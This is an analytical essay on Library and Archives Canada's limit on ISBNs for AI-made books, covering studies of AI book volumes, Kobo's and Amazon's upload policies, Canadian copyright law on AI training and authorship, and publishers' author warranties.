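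There is also a practical argument for a definition that covers only the text. An author knows whether she pasted AI text into her manuscript, but she may not know how far a chatbot conversation months earlier shaped her ending. A declaration works best when the person signing it can answer its questions, and the Guild's difficulties with outlining show that this is harder when the definition also covers planning.

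Some writers would rule out AI altogether. Avis reports that the Society of Authors withdrew an Ethical AI Charter a week after launching it, because members objected that no use of AI is ethical. That position is clear, but a declaration based on it would exclude anyone whose word processor has an AI grammar checker.

Avis understands the instinct to separate human-written books from AI-created ones, but doubts that a reader could find the difference in the finished book. If either a person or a machine could have written the same page, it may seem odd to treat it differently depending on which did. But people often care how something was made even when they can't tell by looking at it. Shoppers pay more for free-range eggs, for example, though they look like any other eggs once cracked. Books are harder to check than eggs, because an inspector can visit a henhouse but writers mostly work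 alone. The distinction therefore depends heavily on whether anyone can enforce a declaration.

The finished text may also contain some evidence of whether a human wrote it. The Publisher's *Readers can’t spot AI translations but still prefer humans* (2026), an issue of a book-trade newsletter, reports that readers couldn't reliably identify AI literary translations but preferred human ones two times out of three. If they were comparing unlabelled versions of the same passage, a reader who guessed that the version she preferred was the human one would have been right about two-thirds of the time. That is too unreliable to justify accusing anybody, but it is better than chance, which suggests that the texts themselves differed.

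*For now we do live in a world where it is possible* (Owen, 2026) quotes Brunella Tipismana Urbano, who argues that people can, for now, detect most AI-generated text. Even if she is right, detection would help with some of the hard cases more than others. Readers might recognize unedited AI chapters, but they could not tell that AI had suggested the murderer in a novel a human wrote. A ghostwritten book would pass any test for AI-generated text, because a person wrote it.

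The Prix Pascal, a French literary prize founded by three technology entrepreneurs, accepts unpublished fiction written with AI. As Avis describes it, entrants submit a technical file on the help they had, and the jury then judges the manuscript. An ISBN agency could ask for something similar in a sentence or two. A writer with an AI-translated novel or a dictated memoir could then describe accurately how she made it, and no one would have to decide whether she counts as its human author.

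## The limit on numbers and the volume of AI-made books

Library and Archives Canada (LAC) caps the number of ISBNs it gives for books made mainly by AI. Many borderline cases matter less under a cap than they would under a ban. If LAC refused ISBNs for such books, it would have to decide whether a woman's dictated memoir was AI-generated before giving her one. Under a cap of, say, ten, she would get the two or three she needs whatever LAC decided. The classification matters only when someone wants more ISBNs than the cap allows, and someone who wants 500 is unlikely to be a borderline case.

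A cap also fits the job of a national library, which is to keep what the country publishes, good or bad. But it does not stop a single harmful book, such as an AI-written guide to wild mushrooms that confuses an edible species with a poisonous one, because that book needs only one ISBN.

The argument for rationing is roughly as follows. AI has made books very cheap to produce and ISBNs in Canada are free, so someone with 300 AI-made books has no reason to ask for fewer than 300 numbers. Requests take up staff time, and the books may then arrive as legal deposit copies, which LAC has to catalogue and store. Because LAC can't use a price to reduce demand, it limits how many numbers it issues.

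Library and Archives Canada could start charging for ISBNs. At $10 a number, a first-time author would pay $20 for a paperback and an EPUB, while someone with 300 AI-made books in both formats would pay $6,000, and nobody would have to ask who wrote the books. But a fee would end a free service for everyone, and a seller whose AI-made books did well could still pay it.

There is strong evidence that AI has made books cheap to produce. It is less clear that the people producing them in bulk want ISBNs, or that limiting ISBNs would save LAC much work.

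### How many AI-made books are on sale

The most thorough counts come from Amazon's ebook store. Reimers and Waldfogel (2026), in *AI and the Quantity and Quality of Creative Products*, used Amazon's search pages to count new English-language ebooks. The number rose from about 100,000 a month between 2020 and mid-2022 to more than 300,000 a month by late 2025. One service they mention offers to help people publish a finished book in under 30 minutes.

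To find out how much of this growth came from AI, they randomly sampled 48,193 of the books and ran 1,000-word previews through Pangram, an AI-text detector. They counted a book as AI if the detector classified any of its preview as machine-written. The share of AI books was close to zero until the end of 2022. It rose to 30% during 2023, 45% during 2024, and more than 60% during 2025.

They also estimated the AI share without a detector, by assuming that people kept releasing human-written books at the 2022 rate and counting everything above that rate as AI. With 300,000 releases a month, up from 100,000, the extra 200,000 would be two-thirds of the total, which is close to what the detector found. This method assumes that nothing else raised output, but the similar results make it unlikely that the detector was badly wrong about the overall trend.

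Non-fiction releases grew fastest. Travel books had 9.1 times as many releases in their busiest month of 2025 as in their busiest month of 2022, and self-help had 5.3 times as many. An AI-written guide to Nova Scotia would be fairly typical of this growth.

The share is lower for novels. In *Generative AI floods and dilutes the market for books*, Chakrabarty, Liu and colleagues (2026) ran the full text of 14,419 self-published genre novels, released between January 2023 and March 2026, through Pangram, which splits a book into passages and labels each one. It flagged more than a quarter of the passages in 20% of the novels. Rogelberg (2026), in *‘They’re likely to get squeezed’*, adds that 2,168 of the novels, or 15%, were more than half AI. This figure is the closest to LAC's category of "primarily" AI-generated books, if LAC means the share of the text.

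The two studies conflict less than they appear to, because Chakrabarty and colleagues left out books that hardly ever sold, and AI-made books are much more likely to be among those. In the sample that Reimers and Waldfogel tested, books with AI text averaged 5.9 reader ratings, against 81.9 for the rest. Chakrabarty and colleagues' lower figure for AI-made books also covers only fiction, is an average over more than three years and excludes books with a little AI text.

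Both studies rely on the same detector, though, and *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) notes that such estimates depend on the detector's accuracy, which varies with how someone produced the text. According to Rogelberg, Originality.ai used its own detector to flag 1,272 of just over 2,000 recent religion books on Amazon, or 63%. The similar figure from a second detector is some reassurance, but it covers only one subject, and Originality.ai sells the detector.

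The damage done by this volume is harder to judge. Chakrabarty and colleagues report that the number of novels selling each quarter grew 19.2-fold while revenue grew 8.9-fold. Both multiples exaggerate the growth because the sample contains only books released since January 2023 and so starts from almost nothing. Their comparison of each book's first 90 days on sale is more informative. Between the 2023 and 2025 releases, average revenue for novels with no AI text fell in seven of eight genres. It rose 35% in the eighth, which includes fantasy and horror, where AI text appeared latest and was least common.

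Reimers and Waldfogel find that authors active before 2023 have not reduced their output, and they estimate that AI books raised consumer surplus, the value readers get beyond what they pay, by about 7% in 2025. Another version of the paper, *AI and the Quantity and Usage of Creative Products*, calls the gain modest. Some AI-heavy novels sell very well. The most successful one in Chakrabarty and colleagues' sample brought in $643,000 on about 80,000 sales. A ban would exclude books like that along with the rest, whereas a cap would leave room for someone who makes one or two.

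### Whether the growth reaches the ISBN system

A Kindle ebook doesn't need an ISBN, so a boom in AI-made books on Amazon may have little effect on an ISBN agency. That seems to have been the case in the United States through 2024. Reimers and Waldfogel cite figures from Bowker, the American ISBN agency, whose count of new books with ISBNs fell from 2.74 million in 2023 to 2.37 million in 2024, even as the share of AI-made books on Amazon rose. They conclude that the influx of AI-made books is mostly digital and centred on Amazon.

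Chakrabarty and colleagues report that Bowker's register listed more than 3.5 million self-published titles for 2025, 38.7% more than in 2024 and about 84% of all titles with ISBNs. Self-published fiction rose faster, by 56%, from 306,781 to 477,104. The fiction figures come from a CBC News article that ownedbycats (2026), a user of the e-book forum MobileRead, quoted at length in the thread *A novelist accused of using AI*. A spokesperson told CBC it might be reasonable to assume that AI tools had made publishing easier, but that this wasn't proof.

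These counts are slightly inconsistent. A rise of 38.7% to 3.5 million implies about 2.5 million self-published titles in 2024, which is more than the 2.37 million that Reimers and Waldfogel give for all titles that year. Bowker may have revised its figures or counted different things. The 2025 increase is probably too large to be due to such changes alone, but the fall in 2024 is less certain.

American figures also can't show how free ISBNs affect demand, because publishers there pay Bowker for their own ISBNs, while many self-publishers take a free one from a platform. An annual count of the ISBNs LAC assigns, broken down by publisher size, would be a much better test. The case for a cap would be strong if the rise came from one-person presses with hundreds of titles each, but if it came from thousands of people with a book or two, a cap would affect almost none of them.

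### LAC's backlog and the cost of a request

The clearest sign of strain in Canada is the wait of up to two months for new accounts, though Library and Archives Canada (LAC) doesn't attribute the wait to AI in its "Significant backlog" notice. The notice appears on ISBN Canada's *International Standard Book Numbers (ISBN)* page. LAC had it on its application page by 3 June 2026, more than four months before the press reported the AI rule.

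Even if AI is behind the backlog, a cap on ISBNs is poorly suited to reducing it. The queue is for new accounts, while the cap limits how many ISBNs a publisher can get once it has an account. If 50 people each applied for an account to publish three AI-made ebooks, staff would have to review all 50 applications, and nobody would come near a cap of ten. The cap would shorten the queue only if it deterred people from applying. It might lengthen the queue, since a publisher that had used up its allowance would be tempted to apply again under another name. LAC forbids this but has to detect it.

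Limiting ISBNs may not save staff time on later requests either. Publishers assign the numbers in a block themselves, so staff make one decision to issue 1,000 ISBNs in a single block, but a hundred to issue them in blocks of ten. Rationing saves time if a publisher gives up after the first refusal, but if it keeps applying, staff may spend more time on it than if they had granted the full request at the start.

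Deposit copies are a stronger reason for a limit. A publisher with 400 AI-made titles, each in paperback and EPUB, owes LAC 400 files, plus 800 printed books if it prints at least 100 copies of each paperback or 400 if its print runs are shorter. LAC has to catalogue all of these and find shelf space for the printed books.

In practice, the number of books deposited would often be smaller, because most AI-made books sell very few copies and the smallest print runs are exempt unless LAC asks for a copy. The cap doesn't change what publishers must deposit, since the requirement doesn't depend on having an ISBN. It might still reduce LAC's work, because a publisher without ISBNs has no entries in LAC's online logbook, and LAC is less likely to know that the publisher's books exist. Cataloguers would then have fewer books to process, but the national collection would be less complete.

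### How Kobo and Amazon deal with the volume

Retailers have faced the same problem on a larger scale. Michael Tamblyn, chief executive of the Canadian e-book company Kobo, told CBC News that it rejected nearly 45% of the books submitted to its self-publishing service in 2025, about 80% of those because it suspected that AI had written all or most of the text. Such rejections had barely been a factor in earlier years. The article gives a book of 10,000 apple pie recipes gathered from the internet as an example of the worst cases.

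Together, the percentages mean that Kobo rejected about 36% of all submissions for suspected AI. Holloway's headline, *Kobo CEO Reveals 45% of Self-Published Submissions Rejected for Suspected AI Content*, wrongly attributes all the rejections to suspected AI. The article itself quotes Tamblyn accurately, including the remark that the rejections amounted to "literally hundreds of thousands of books". If that means at least 200,000, Kobo received at least 440,000 submissions and rejected about 160,000 for suspected AI.

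However, nobody outside Kobo can check its judgements. The Next Web's *Kobo rejected 45% of self-published books last year, mostly over AI* (2026) notes that Kobo hasn't published its totals or its method. Tamblyn has said that the detectors Kobo tried often made mistakes, so the company looks mainly for poor quality. It could therefore reject a clumsy novel written by a person and accept a polished one generated by AI. Kobo hasn't said how many human-written books it rejected.

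LAC could hardly copy this approach. A shop may decline a book because it is bad, but an ISBN does not indicate quality. Refusing numbers to bad writers would be quite different from LAC's present job, and it would require people to read the books.

Amazon limits the number of titles its users can publish instead of reading the books. In September 2023 it limited each user of Kindle Direct Publishing (KDP), its self-publishing service, to three new titles a day. Publishers Weekly reported at the time that Amazon had not yet seen a spike in publishing and wanted to guard against abuse. Amazon introduced a limit of ten titles in 2025. *Amazon Cuts KDP Weekly Upload Limit* (Holloway, 2026) reports that the limit has been two new titles per format per week since 21 September 2026. An author can therefore still publish two books a week, each as an ebook, a paperback and a hardback. The allowance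 resets every Sunday, and books already on sale are unaffected.

The old limit of three titles a day allowed 1,095 a year, which restrained almost nobody. The new limit of two a week allows 104 a year in each format, still far more than one person could write unaided. Entangled Text's *Rowohlt drops Orélien's novel* (2026) reports that the romance novelist Coral Hart told the Guardian she had written 370 novels with AI since 2025 under 21 pen names. Even if she began on the first day of 2025, she has averaged nearly four novels a week, so the new limit would roughly halve her pace on a single account.

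LAC's limit applies only to AI-made books, so LAC has to know which books those are, whereas Amazon's cap applies to every new title. Separately from the cap, Amazon KDP's *Content Guidelines* require publishers to disclose AI-generated text, images and translations, but not the use of AI to help with ideas, editing or error-checking. Under these guidelines, text that AI created counts as AI-generated "even if you applied substantial edits afterwards", while LAC's rule leaves open whether an AI draft rewritten by a person counts as AI-made.

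Amazon's AI disclosure rule has caused almost as much confusion as LAC's. After an article claimed that Amazon had tightened the rule in 2026, Entangled Text's *95 copies of Amazon's KDP AI rule show no change since 2023* (2026) compared the current page with 94 archived copies and found the same wording in all of them. Entangled Text sells AI writing tools, so it has an interest in the subject, but anyone can repeat the comparison. Reimers and Waldfogel point out that Amazon doesn't pass the disclosures on to customers. An author who tells Amazon about using AI therefore need not lose sales, whereas one who tells LAC may get fewer ISBNs.

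Indie Author Magazine reports that Barnes & Noble and the distributor Draft2Digital are also struggling with AI spam. Draft2Digital's chief executive, Kris Austin, distinguishes books that authors write with AI tools from "book spam", which is often entirely AI-generated non-fiction with false and sometimes dangerous information.

### Whether a cap reduces the number of books

Amazon's experience so far is not encouraging. Its monthly book releases kept rising for two years after the first cap, although they might have risen faster without it.

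Part of the reason may be that much of the volume comes from people who each make a moderate number of books. Chakrabarty and colleagues looked at 824 author names that had released at least one AI-heavy novel, and only 311 published faster afterwards. Among the 385 names that went on to release more such novels, the most productive quarter accounted for 60.5% of the later ones, and the other nearly 290 names produced the rest. The most prolific names released dozens of books a year, within Amazon's allowance of 104.

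One person can use several names, so the real concentration is higher than this. Hart's 21 names would count as 21 authors in the study, but at LAC they could all belong to one publisher, and that publisher would need 740 ISBNs to issue her 370 novels as ebooks and paperbacks. LAC could therefore notice her more easily than a researcher could. It could also set its cap far lower than Amazon's. A cap of ten ISBNs a year would affect anyone who published more than five AI-made books in two formats that year.

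### Objections to the cap

The sellers flooding Amazon with AI-made books seem able to do without LAC. They can use retailers' identifiers or ISBNs from platforms, and a seller with a business address abroad may be able to get ISBNs from another country's agency.

The objection that publishers can get round the cap is weaker for bookshops and libraries, where an independent ISBN matters most. Getting round it also takes money or effort, and a business that relies on publishing many books is sensitive to both. Chakrabarty and colleagues cite a report that Hart sold about 50,000 copies of more than 200 novels in one year, or roughly 250 copies each, and at that level a small extra cost per title adds up.

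A publisher refused in Canada could not count on getting a large block of ISBNs from another country's agency. The international rules already allow agencies to ration ISBNs for new publishers to some extent, so an agency could limit AI-made books without adopting a rule that mentions AI.

Prolific human publishers have a different complaint. According to Slashdot's *AI-Generated Books Confront Publishing Industry With Big Questions* (2026), which relays the Guardian's report, Hart knows of authors who hire more than a dozen ghostwriters. Twelve ghostwriters who each finish four novels a year would produce 48 books, which would need 192 ISBNs if each were published in four formats. The cap wouldn't apply because people wrote the books, but the request alone wouldn't distinguish them from AI-generated ones.

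This publisher could answer LAC's questions fairly easily, because she would have contracts and invoices from her ghostwriters. A writer who works alone and fast has fewer documents to show. In 2023, Amazon let the few publishers affected by its cap ask for an exception, and LAC could do the same. A delay of a few weeks is a nuisance for a writer with a publication date, but much less serious than Kobo's refusal to sell the book.

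LAC does not disclose the size of its cap, which is harder to defend when Amazon publishes both its limit and the hour when it resets. Honest publishers can plan around Amazon's limit, and although dishonest ones can upload exactly two titles a week, the limit still serves its purpose. If LAC is worried that people will request one ISBN fewer than the maximum, it could publish the point at which it starts asking questions and keep the maximum private. Small presses would then know when to have their paperwork ready.

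## Copyright and what an ISBN rule can do about it

Global News used the phrase "copyright threats" in its headline about LAC's rule. The phrase could refer to three different problems, and limiting ISBNs does very little about any of them. AI companies copy books to train their systems, often without permission. A book made with AI may copy or imitate someone else's. And AI-made text may have no copyright at all, in which case anyone could reprint it. The federal government's 2023 consultation on copyright and generative AI dealt with the three separately because each involves a different part of the law.

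### Training AI on books

To train a language model, a developer copies a huge amount of text and has software adjust the model's numerical settings until it predicts each next word well. The finished model doesn't store the books as files, although it can sometimes reproduce passages from them. The dispute is mainly about the copies the developer makes at the start. Canada's Copyright Act gives a book's copyright owner the sole right to reproduce all or a substantial part of it in any material form. On a plain reading, that includes copying a novel into a training set.

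Fair dealing lets people copy works without permission for certain purposes, including research, private study and education, as long as the copying is fair. In the leading case, *CCH Canadian v. Law Society of Upper Canada* (2004), the Supreme Court decided that a law library could photocopy judgments and articles for lawyers. The Court interpreted research broadly enough to include work for paying clients, so an AI company could argue that training is research even though it sells the result.

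The Court also listed six factors for judging fairness: the purpose of the copying, its character, its amount, the alternatives to it, the nature of the work, and the effect on the work. Developers copy entire books, which usually counts against them, though the Court accepted that a researcher may need to copy a whole article.

The effect on the work is harder to judge. Novelists could cite Chakrabarty and colleagues' finding that early revenue fell in most genres for novels with no AI text. An AI company could reply that copyright has never protected writers from competition, and that a reader who picks a different romance novel isn't reading a copy of the first one. The novelists would answer that these competitors exist only because someone copied their books.

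No Canadian court had ruled on fair dealing and AI training by July 2026, according to the law professor Michael Geist (2026). He describes a decision in India, where the news agency ANI had sued OpenAI. The court agreed with OpenAI that it used the material only for training, that this use neither competed with ANI nor harmed its business, and that ChatGPT served the public interest. The court saw no harm largely because ANI offered no evidence of lost subscribers or revenue, so Canadian authors who can document lost sales might do better. The Indian case still has to go to a full trial, but Geist thinks applying *CCH* to training data could have real implications in Canada.

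### Where the copying happened

Canadian authors may lose copyright suits over AI training before a court considers fair dealing. On 24 November 2026 the Federal Court struck four authors' class action against Meta over its Llama models. According to Entangled Text's *Canadian court strikes authors' Meta AI lawsuit* (2026), the court did so because the copying and training happened in the United States. Authors have similar suits against Meta in British Columbia and Quebec, where the company made the same argument at a hearing in October.

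News publishers have had more success so far. On 13 November the Ontario Court of Appeal let a group that includes The Globe and Mail and CBC/Radio-Canada go ahead with a lawsuit against OpenAI (BNN Bloomberg, *Court allows news publishers' copyright lawsuit against OpenAI to go ahead*, 2026). OpenAI had argued that the case belonged in an American court.

The two rulings are compatible, because the Ontario dispute has so far been about whether the province's courts can hear the case. The copyright lawyer Barry Sookman (2025) points out that the lower court left open whether the alleged infringement falls within the territorial scope of the Copyright Act, so the publishers could still lose their copyright claim for the same reason as the authors. They are also suing for unjust enrichment and breach of contract, and those claims might survive if the copyright claim failed.

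Four of the news publishers in that group opened a second case on 6 October by suing Anthropic in Ontario. According to PayAuthors' *Postmedia, Torstar, The Globe and Mail and The Canadian Press sue Anthropic* (2026), they allege that the company scraped, and still scrapes, their sites without a licence in order to train its Claude models.

If other courts follow the Federal Court, a Canadian law requiring permission for training would do little for a novelist whose book a company copies in California. It would mostly affect companies and researchers who train their systems in Canada.

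### What each side wants from Ottawa

Publishers' and authors' groups want AI developers to ask for consent and pay for licences. The Coalition for the Diversity of Cultural Expressions, which represents more than 50 organisations in book publishing, film and other fields, wants the government to promise not to create a copyright exemption for AI training. *News, cultural groups want clarity on copyright after Ottawa releases AI strategy* (Karadeglija, 2026) reports that News Media Canada wants the same promise. An exemption would leave the groups with little bargaining power, because companies would no longer need to buy licences for training.

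Library associations have argued that copying for training falls outside copyright owners' exclusive rights. They reason that copyright is about copies that let people read or enjoy a work, whereas a computer looking for patterns extracts facts about the language, which nobody owns. If they are right, developers need neither an exemption nor a fair dealing defence. Libraries are also concerned that a historian who wants to analyse 20,000 old novels by computer could hardly get permission for each one, especially when many of the owners are impossible to find.

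The weakness of this argument is that the Copyright Act covers reproduction in general and makes no exception for copies that no one reads. It is also more persuasive for the historian, whose word counts don't compete with anyone's book, than for a company whose product generates novels. Parliament could treat the two differently by exempting non-commercial research and leaving companies to buy licences. The European Union already has separate rules for research and other text mining. Collectives such as Copibec, which license copying on behalf of many authors, could spare companies from negotiating with each one.

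The federal government hasn't chosen a side on AI training. Its consultation closed in January 2024, and its 2025 report on the responses described creators who opposed training without consent and pay, and technology companies that wanted the law to allow more of it.

The government's next obvious opportunity to address copyright was its national AI strategy, released on 4 June 2026, according to *Canada’s AI for All Strategy* (Promislow, Burns and colleagues, 2026). The strategy includes $2.3 billion in new and expanded funding and aims to get more Canadians using AI. The word "copyright" doesn't appear in its roughly 50 pages, even though the minister responsible for AI had promised the previous summer to address the subject. Global News reported the government's response in its headline, *Canada’s AI strategy doesn’t mention copyright. Ottawa says ‘stay tuned’*.

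Paul Deegan, who runs News Media Canada, told Karadeglija that the omission was troubling for book and music publishers as well as for news. Taylor Owen of McGill University called it "conspicuous". In October EconoTimes reported that Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada was still considering whether to deal with the concerns through copyright policy or by other means. The federal Competition Bureau says Canada has yet to clarify whether developers need permission to mine text.

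### Whether an AI-made book copies another

Canadian law on copying is more settled, because its basic rules don't depend on the technology. A book infringes copyright if it reproduces a substantial part of another book without permission or an exception. Anyone can use a style, genre or general idea. A gloomy AI-generated mystery about a retired detective on Cape Breton can resemble dozens of existing novels without infringing any of them.

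A book can also infringe without copying any sentences. In the 2013 case *Cinar Corporation v. Robinson*, the Supreme Court ruled for Claude Robinson, an artist who had designed a children's television series based on *Robinson Crusoe*. The producers of a later series had copied his characters' personalities and appearance, among other features, and the Court judged those features together instead of one by one. An AI-made mystery in which every sentence was new could infringe in the same way if it took its detective, his family, the village and the order of the clues from one novel.

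Two people who independently write similar books don't infringe each other's copyright, because neither has copied the other. AI makes this rule harder to apply. Suppose a woman has never read a certain thriller, but her AI system was trained on it and gives her its plot. Although she didn't knowingly copy anything, the similarity isn't a coincidence. A publisher that prints the result could be liable even if it doesn't know where the plot came from, since ignorance isn't generally a defence to making infringing copies. Canadian courts haven't yet decided how much of the liability belongs to the AI company.

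A Canadian visual artist's proposed class action in the Federal Court against Stability AI, Midjourney, Google and Runway AI may provide some answers. According to Canadian Lawyer, he alleges that the companies copied millions of images to train their systems, and that the systems reproduce copyrighted works and mimic artists' distinctive styles. The complaint about style is likely to be the hardest to win, because copyright doesn't protect a style by itself.

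LAC's declaration doesn't help to identify infringing books. Someone who retypes another author's cookbook can truthfully say that a human wrote it, and an AI-made travel guide may copy nobody. AI-made books and infringing books overlap when a publisher uses AI to imitate each new bestseller. A cap might stop that publisher from getting ISBNs for 200 imitations, but it would also stop a publisher with 200 harmless AI-made books, and it would let the first few imitations through.

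### Who owns the text AI produces

Copyright in Canada protects only original works, and *CCH* is also the leading case on originality. An original work must come from an author who used skill and judgment to produce it and didn't copy it from another work. It needn't be creative or new, but producing it must take more skill and judgment than "a purely mechanical exercise" would.

*CCH* is useful here because it involved several kinds of text. The publishers printed court judgments with summaries they had written. The Supreme Court found that the summaries were original, since somebody had to decide what mattered in each judgment and how to express it. It found that the publishers had no copyright in the judgments themselves, because they had only added basic details such as dates and corrected small mistakes in grammar and spelling.

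By that standard, someone who has AI write a travel guide and then fixes the typos probably has no copyright in the text. If she generates 400 descriptions of beaches, picks the best 60 and arranges them into a two-week route, she may well own copyright in the selection and arrangement. A competitor could then reuse some of the descriptions, but not the whole guide in the same order. Whatever she writes herself is protected. No Canadian court has decided whether long and detailed prompting could count as enough skill and judgment to make her the author of the AI's sentences.

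Copyright therefore doesn't separate books in the same way as LAC's limit, which seems to depend mostly on how much of the text AI produced. The difference is clearest for translations. If a publisher has AI translate a living author's Portuguese novel into English, LAC would probably treat the English edition as primarily AI-generated. The translation might have no separate copyright, but the author also controls translations of her novel, so nobody could reprint the English edition without her permission.

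Parliament could change who owns AI output. In a 2021 consultation, the federal government suggested three options: limiting copyright to works by humans, treating the person who arranged for the work as its author, or creating a new set of rights for AI-made works. Under the second option, the woman with the travel guide would own all of it. Her book would still be AI-made, so LAC's limit could still apply.

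### The Suryast case

The closest Canada has come to testing AI authorship involves a picture called *Suryast*. Ankit Sahni, an intellectual property lawyer from New Delhi, gave an AI program called RAGHAV a photograph he had taken of a sunset, Van Gogh's *The Starry Night* as a style guide, and a number for how strongly to apply the style. The program then produced the picture. In December 2021 the Canadian Intellectual Property Office registered copyright in it, with Sahni and RAGHAV as co-authors.

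Nobody at the office had considered whether an AI could be an author, so this registration wasn't official recognition of one. CIPPIC, a public-interest technology law clinic, explains that the online system issues certificates instantly and that the office doesn't verify the details applicants give. In Excess Copyright's *Does Being Interested In Whether AI Can Be An Author* (2026), the lawyer Howard Knopf jokes that he could register an AI-made roll of toilet paper for $63. A certificate is evidence of copyright, but an opponent can easily rebut it. The US Copyright Office, which does examine applications, refused to register *Suryast*. India registered the image and later issued a notice of withdrawal.

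In July 2024, CIPPIC applied to the Federal Court for a declaration that there is no copyright in *Suryast* or, failing that, that Sahni is its only author (CIPPIC, 2024). It also asked the court to remove the registration, or at least to remove RAGHAV's name from it.

The clinic's main argument is that the Copyright Act assumes a human author, which it says the Federal Court of Appeal has confirmed. The clinic also argues that a program can't exercise skill and judgment because it only computes, and that Sahni isn't the author either because he contributed an idea and a few mechanical choices, while the software produced the image.

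Sahni argues that his skill and judgment in taking the photograph and RAGHAV's own interpretation of it through colour and brushstrokes were both essential. He adds that the Act already recognises non-human "makers" of films, and that protecting AI-assisted works encourages innovation. The comparison with films doesn't seem very strong, because a film's maker can be a company, which can own property and sue, whereas a program can do neither. Sahni's registration avoids this difficulty by listing him as the sole owner.

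The industry group Music Publishers Canada takes a position between the two. It agrees that only a human can be an author, but wants courts to look at how each creator used AI and how much skill and judgment they contributed. This would suit most books better than a general rule because authors use AI in different ways, but it would also leave many authors unsure whether they own copyright until somebody sues.

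The case may not tell authors much, however, about who owns a chapter that AI wrote from a prompt. Knopf doubts that CIPPIC is an "interested person" entitled to challenge the registration, since CIPPIC doesn't claim any right in the image and nobody is accused of infringement. The court could dismiss the application for that reason, or simply take RAGHAV's name off the register.

The case has also moved slowly. In June 2026, nearly two years after the application began, the Federal Court allowed Music Publishers Canada to intervene. The group filed its arguments on 15 July, and the court doesn't appear to have ruled yet.

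In infonews.ca's *Can AI be an author?*, a spokesperson for the federal department that houses the intellectual property office says that courts determine authorship and that the office takes no position. LAC has gone further with ISBNs by requiring a declaration about who wrote the book, but like the intellectual property office, it starts by accepting what the applicant says. Sahni's application disclosed that AI was involved, but an applicant who gave only his own name would have received a certificate just as quickly.

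### Whether an AI-made book can meet LAC's rights terms

LAC's conditions provide an argument against giving AI-made books any ISBNs. Publishers have to confirm that they hold or control rights in what they publish. If nobody owns purely AI-made text, its publisher has no rights to hold and can't honestly accept the terms.

The wording of Library and Archives Canada's terms makes this argument hard to assess. To open a profile, publishers must agree that they are "legally authorized to publish hold the intellectual property rights for of" their publications. This seems to be two versions of the sentence combined by mistake. The missing word could be "and", which would require the publisher to have permission and own the rights, or "or", in which case permission would be enough. The terms for requesting ISBNs are grammatical, and require publishers to be "legally authorized to publish and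 control the content of the publications".

Under the strict reading, a publisher must own the text, so a plain paperback of an out-of-copyright classic couldn't have an ISBN. Stephen Leacock, for example, published *Sunshine Sketches of a Little Town* in 1912 and died in 1944, and his Canadian copyright ended 50 years later. Any press in Ontario can now print the book without permission, but it doesn't own the text. Choosing a new typeface wouldn't give it copyright either, since the Supreme Court in *CCH* used a change of font as an example of a change too trivial to count. LAC is unlikely to want to exclude such reprints, and it doesn't list them among its ineligible products.

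The press can meet both terms if they are read more sensibly. It is authorized to publish Leacock in the sense that anyone may legally do so, and it controls the content in the sense that it decides what goes into its own edition, although it can't stop another press from printing the same stories. The publisher of an AI-made travel guide is in the same position, so the guide can probably meet LAC's rights terms even if none of it is under copyright.

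The Ontario press can confirm that Leacock's text is free to use by looking up when he died, but the publisher of the guide doesn't know whether a paragraph about Peggy's Cove closely follows one from a copyrighted guidebook. If it does, the publisher wasn't authorized to print it and has unknowingly broken LAC's terms. This can happen with a human author too, but a publisher can ask a human author where a paragraph came from. That difference is a good reason to check AI-made books for copying, but it doesn't justify treating all of them as unauthorized.

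AI companies' terms of use don't solve the problem. They commonly transfer to the user whatever rights the company has in the output, but the company can't transfer a copyright that doesn't exist or rights in a passage that belongs to another author.

A victory for Sahni could make LAC's terms harder to meet. If a program could be a co-author, somebody would have to hold its share of the copyright, and the publisher would need to show that it had that person's permission. The Leacock paperback is a simple case because there is no author to ask.

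The cap also supports the lenient reading, because LAC would have no reason to limit ISBNs for AI-made books if its rights terms already excluded such books.

### What LAC can do about copyright

LAC controls who gets its ISBNs, but this gives it almost no influence over AI training. Meta and OpenAI don't need ISBNs to build a language model. By the time someone requests an ISBN for an AI-made book, the developer has long since copied the books used for training, and it loses nothing if LAC refuses. The limit could slightly reduce demand for AI writing tools, but companies sell their systems for so many other uses that they would hardly notice.

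LAC can do a little more about infringement. If a court found that a publisher had copied someone's novel, LAC could conclude that the publisher wasn't authorized to publish it and suspend the publisher's account. That would make it harder for the publisher to get ISBNs for its next books, but it wouldn't compensate the novelist or take the copied book off sale. She would need a court or the retailer's help for that.

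Refusing ISBNs could even make copying slightly harder to pursue. An author who finds her work in another book can look up its publisher in ISBN Canada's public directory of registrants. If the publisher instead sells the book only through Amazon under a pen name, she first has to find out who the publisher is.

Copyright ownership doesn't depend on LAC either. Neither declaring that a human wrote a book nor exceeding the limit on AI-made books changes whether the publisher owns the copyright. But if a publisher tells LAC that AI wrote a guide and later sues a competitor for reprinting it, the competitor could offer that statement as evidence that the guide had no human author. The competitor would need such evidence because the Copyright Act presumes that copyright exists unless the defendant proves otherwise. The publisher of an AI-made book therefore has a reason besides the cap to tell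 LAC that a person wrote it.

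## Declarations, contracts and trust in publishing

A publisher that declares a human wrote its book is usually passing on what the author said. The publisher makes Library and Archives Canada's (LAC's) declaration by registering with ISBN Canada, and literary prizes rely on the publisher's word that the book is eligible. Only the author knows first-hand how she wrote it. Her editor first sees the manuscript when it arrives, a prize jury sees the finished text, and ISBN Canada's staff may know little more than the title and format. A bookseller who sees a respected imprint, an ISBN and a prize sticker on one cover might assume that several organisations had checked who wrote the book, when all of them relied on a single assurance from the author.

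If that assurance is false, the publisher can be harmed as well as the author. A self-publisher makes the declaration about her own work, so she knows whether it is true and could lose her own ISBN account if it isn't. But if a novelist lies to her publishing house, the publisher makes a false declaration without knowing it and could lose its access to ISBNs, which would delay the books of every other author on its list. LAC's rule doesn't distinguish between a publisher that lies and one that believed its author. The publisher may also have paid an advance and printed the book by the time the lie is discovered, so it uses the contract to pass some of the loss back to the author.

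### What publishers ask of authors

Coach House Books asks its writers to be open about any AI-generated material in their work, and its authors affirm in their contracts that there is none. Alana Wilcox, its editorial director, told The Canadian Press in October 2026 that "there is no reliable way to police this". She considers the available detectors unreliable. She also points out that they are AI systems, and Coach House doesn't want to support technology that developers trained on its books without permission.

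ECW Press relies on its warranty clause, according to Avis. In a warranty, the author guarantees something about the work and is liable if it is untrue. Publishers have long trusted authors' warranties against plagiarism and libel, which they can't rule out by checking either. No editor, for example, has read every book an author might have copied.

A warranty about AI is harder to enforce than one about plagiarism. Someone who suspects plagiarism can look for the original and compare the two passages. AI-generated text usually has no original, so the publisher has to prove how the author worked, often years earlier and on her own computer.

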